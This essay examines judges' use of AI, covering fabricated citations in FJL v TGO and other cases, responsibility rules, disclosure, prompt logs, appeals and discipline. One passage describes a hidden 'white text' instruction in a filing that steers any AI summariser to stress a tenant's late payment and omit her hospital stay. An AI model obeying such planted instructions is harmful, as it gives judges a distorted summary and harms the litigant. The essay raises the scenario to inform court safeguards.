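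In *FJL v TGO*, nobody has admitted anything. A wealthy father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge, a lawyer sitting temporarily, ordered that they stay, and in a second judgment put that order into effect while the father sought to appeal. Shortly before the next hearing, the father's lawyers submitted a list of errors in the second judgment. Some real cases had the wrong references, and some quotations combined passages from different judgments. The judgment also cites a nonexistent case, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, in five paragraphs. A court researcher and the senior librarian of the Johannesburg advocates' society confirmed the errors.

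Opperman thought AI was the "most plausible explanation" for the errors in *Lubbe*, but she did not find that the acting judge had used it, because he had not had a chance to explain. The appeal still failed. Her colleagues found the order correct, and she reached the same result by redoing the analysis with real law. She said she would send her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers. The court's standard induction warns acting judges not to rely on AI for citations or case summaries, but it did not prevent the errors.

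The evidence about the Quebec decision is thinner. The newspaper La Presse reported in March 2026 that a ruling cited case law that didn't exist, which led to suspicions that the judge had used AI. The Canadian Press report carried by Narcity gives no proof of AI use and doesn't name the judge or the person who found the problem. The episode added urgency to the Quebec courts' work on their guidelines.

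*U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports an account of *Campos v. Munoz* by Yvonne Campos, a judge in San Diego. She said that a California appeal court reprimanded a trial judge in March 2026 for signing an order without checking false citations the parties had submitted. She took the ruling as notice that judges risk discipline for signing AI-generated work unchecked. Her account doesn't explain how anyone established that AI was involved or who noticed the false citations. The trial judge's error was failing to check the citations, and it would have been the same error if a lawyer had made up the cases without AI.

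In the three incidents where we know who noticed the error, it was a lawyer for a party with a reason to look. None of the courts caught the error before issuing the ruling. Opperman wrote that she could find no reported American case in which a judge had delegated legal reasoning to AI. The admissions by Neals and Wingate don't strictly contradict her, because the judges made them in letters and it was staff who had used the AI. But they show that searching reported cases is a poor way to find out how often this happens.

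Courts also disagree about what should happen to the ruling. In July 2026, in a case that Opperman quotes, India's Supreme Court set aside a tribunal's decision that an appeal tribunal had confirmed. It held that a decision based on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if they did not affect the result. This rule spares the losing party from having to prove what influenced the judge. In the South African case, though, it would have reopened the question of the children's school in the middle of the year over errors that they and their mother had nothing to do with. India's rule is a stronger deterrent, but Opperman's approach of deciding the matter afresh with real law protects the parties better when the appeal court can do so quickly.

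### Responsibility for errors a judge can't see

The English position statement requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and holds her "fully accountable". Quebec's courts add, "No error can be attributed to the tool used."

For invented cases, this is a good rule. A judge or clerk can look up a citation in a minute, and a judge who signs a ruling without making sure someone has checked is at fault. It's also reasonable that Neals and Wingate had to answer for their staff, since judges choose their own clerks and decide what leaves chambers. Without a clear rule, people can easily blame the wrong person. The faulty South African judgment stated that the mother's junior lawyer had supplied some of the false references, and lawyers for both sides had to assure the court that she had not.

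Other errors can't be caught by looking something up. A party can hide instructions in a filing as "white text", which software can read but people can't see because it is white on a white background. The landlord's lawyer could hide a sentence telling any AI tool to emphasise the tenant's late payment and omit her stay in hospital. The judge would see an ordinary document and a plausible summary. The English guidance warns about white text and says it underlines the judge's personal responsibility. Quebec's courts tell judges to check the content, source and format of documents before giving them to a tool. Few judges know how to find hidden text, so it would make more sense for the court's technical staff to remove it from every filing.

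Under the English guidance, judges also "must always read the underlying documents". A judge who does this will notice that the summary left out the hospital, but Quebec's courts warn that checking can cancel out the apparent time savings. If she turned to AI because she couldn't get through her files, she will be blamed under the rule for a mistake it didn't help her avoid.

Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, calls this kind of position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argues that a human operator with limited control over an automated system may similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the people behind it. A judge would be in much the same position if she approved a thousand recommendations because her court expected her to.

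Defenders of full responsibility can argue that it affects what judges do before anything goes wrong. If a judge knows she will answer even for errors she can't detect, she has a strong reason not to use a tool she can't check, which is the choice Quebec's courts recommend when in doubt. The argument depends on her being free to refuse the tool, so it fails if her court has already increased her caseload on the assumption that AI will read the files.

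Matching responsibility to control would be fairer. The judge should answer for the decision and for any error she could have found with reasonable effort in the time she had. The court should answer for how much time it gives her, for removing hidden text, and for testing how often its tool misses precedents. The vendor should answer for defects it knew about and didn't disclose. The AI Act moves in this direction by giving providers and courts separate duties, whereas most judicial guidance focuses on the person who signs.

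### Disclosure, logs, appeals and discipline

Whoever is responsible for a mistake, someone has to find out what happened, but in most places litigants have no right to know whether the judge used AI. England imposes no general duty to disclose it, and New Zealand tells judges that they don't need to. By contrast, *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative pour les tribunaux* (2025), from the Council of Europe's justice commission, CEPEJ, gives parties "the right to know" which elements of a decision generative AI assisted. *The right to a human judge*, an analysis by the South African law firm Webber Wentzel, quotes that phrase and adds that no binding instrument anywhere seems to require judges to disclose their use of AI. From December 2027, the AI Act will come close to such a requirement, because courts will have to inform people when they use a high-risk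 tool to help make decisions about them.

In the recent South African case *Absa Bank v Masina*, a bank wanted to repossess a Mercedes, and the buyer, Masina, said that the bank had not credited some of his payments. The judge, J Wentzel-Thompson, asked ChatGPT to reconcile the buyer's records with the bank's and found that the bank had counted the payments. ITWeb reports that the judge disclosed the use of ChatGPT in the judgment, and described checking the reconciliation and being satisfied with it. Under Quebec's guidelines, the judge should not have used AI for a disputed question of fact. But because of the disclosure, Masina knows what to challenge. He would have been better off if the judge had sent him the reconciliation before ruling, when he could still have pointed out any payment that ChatGPT had matched wrongly.

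English civil courts may soon have stricter rules on AI for witnesses than for judges. In October 2026, the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, recommended that witnesses declare that AI neither generated nor influenced the substance of their statements. Influence includes affecting which facts a statement includes, even if the witness writes every word, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents*. Judges' use of AI was outside the council's remit, as Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026) notes. One reason for the difference is that a witness's statement is evidence, while a judge has to justify her conclusions in public. But if AI can distort a witness's account by changing which facts are emphasised, it can distort a judge's understanding of the case in the same way.

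Disclosure depends on the judge's honesty and memory. Webber Wentzel points out that without disclosure, a suspicious litigant could prove little. South African law keeps judges' deliberations confidential and presumes that they honour their oath, so even with a dozen confirmed errors, Opperman reached only a "most plausible explanation". A log of the judge's prompts and the tool's answers could supply some of the missing evidence and would help a losing party contest an AI draft. Arthur Goldstuck, a technology analyst quoted by ITWeb, wants such records to include the model used and the judge's own checks.

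Judges have a good reason to resist giving such logs to the parties, since a judge's questions can reveal doubts that she later resolved. Courts could seal the logs and let an appeal court or disciplinary body open them only for a specific reason, such as a citation to a case that doesn't exist. They would have to keep the logs for longer than the six-month minimum the AI Act sets for high-risk systems, because many appeals take longer than that. The logs also cover only the official tool, so a judge who expects her superiors to read them may instead use a chatbot on her own phone, where the court keeps no record.

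A false citation can be exposed on appeal without a log, because it appears in the judgment, but someone has to check it. At the Stanford conference that Saxena covered, panelists said that three-quarters of litigants come to court without a lawyer. These litigants might ask a chatbot to check the judge's citations, which is risky. When the South African judge E Bezuidenhout used ChatGPT to check citations in *Mavundla*, where lawyers had cited cases that didn't exist, ChatGPT identified one of the doubtful cases as real and relevant, though it was neither.

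Appeals also do little about the judge who erred. In *FJL v TGO*, for example, the order stood. Discipline is supposed to fill that gap. Opperman argues that false citations are more serious when they come from a judge than from a lawyer, because no opponent checks a judgment before the judge delivers it. She also found that South Africa has no clear way to discipline an acting judge whose term has ended. Declining to reappoint the person is easy, but it puts no finding on the record and doesn't protect the person's future clients. She chose the Legal Practice Council because acting judges remain registered lawyers throughout.

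Appeals and discipline both start from something visibly wrong in the judgment. Suppose the judge in the tenant's case asks a tool who should win, checks every citation in its draft, and signs it. The citations are sound and the reasons are plausible, so an appeal court has nothing to correct and a disciplinary body has nothing to investigate. If she disclosed the draft, others would know she had used it, but they would still need a record of what she thought before she opened the tool to tell whether she had decided the case herself. Only Quebec's optional checklist calls for such a record.
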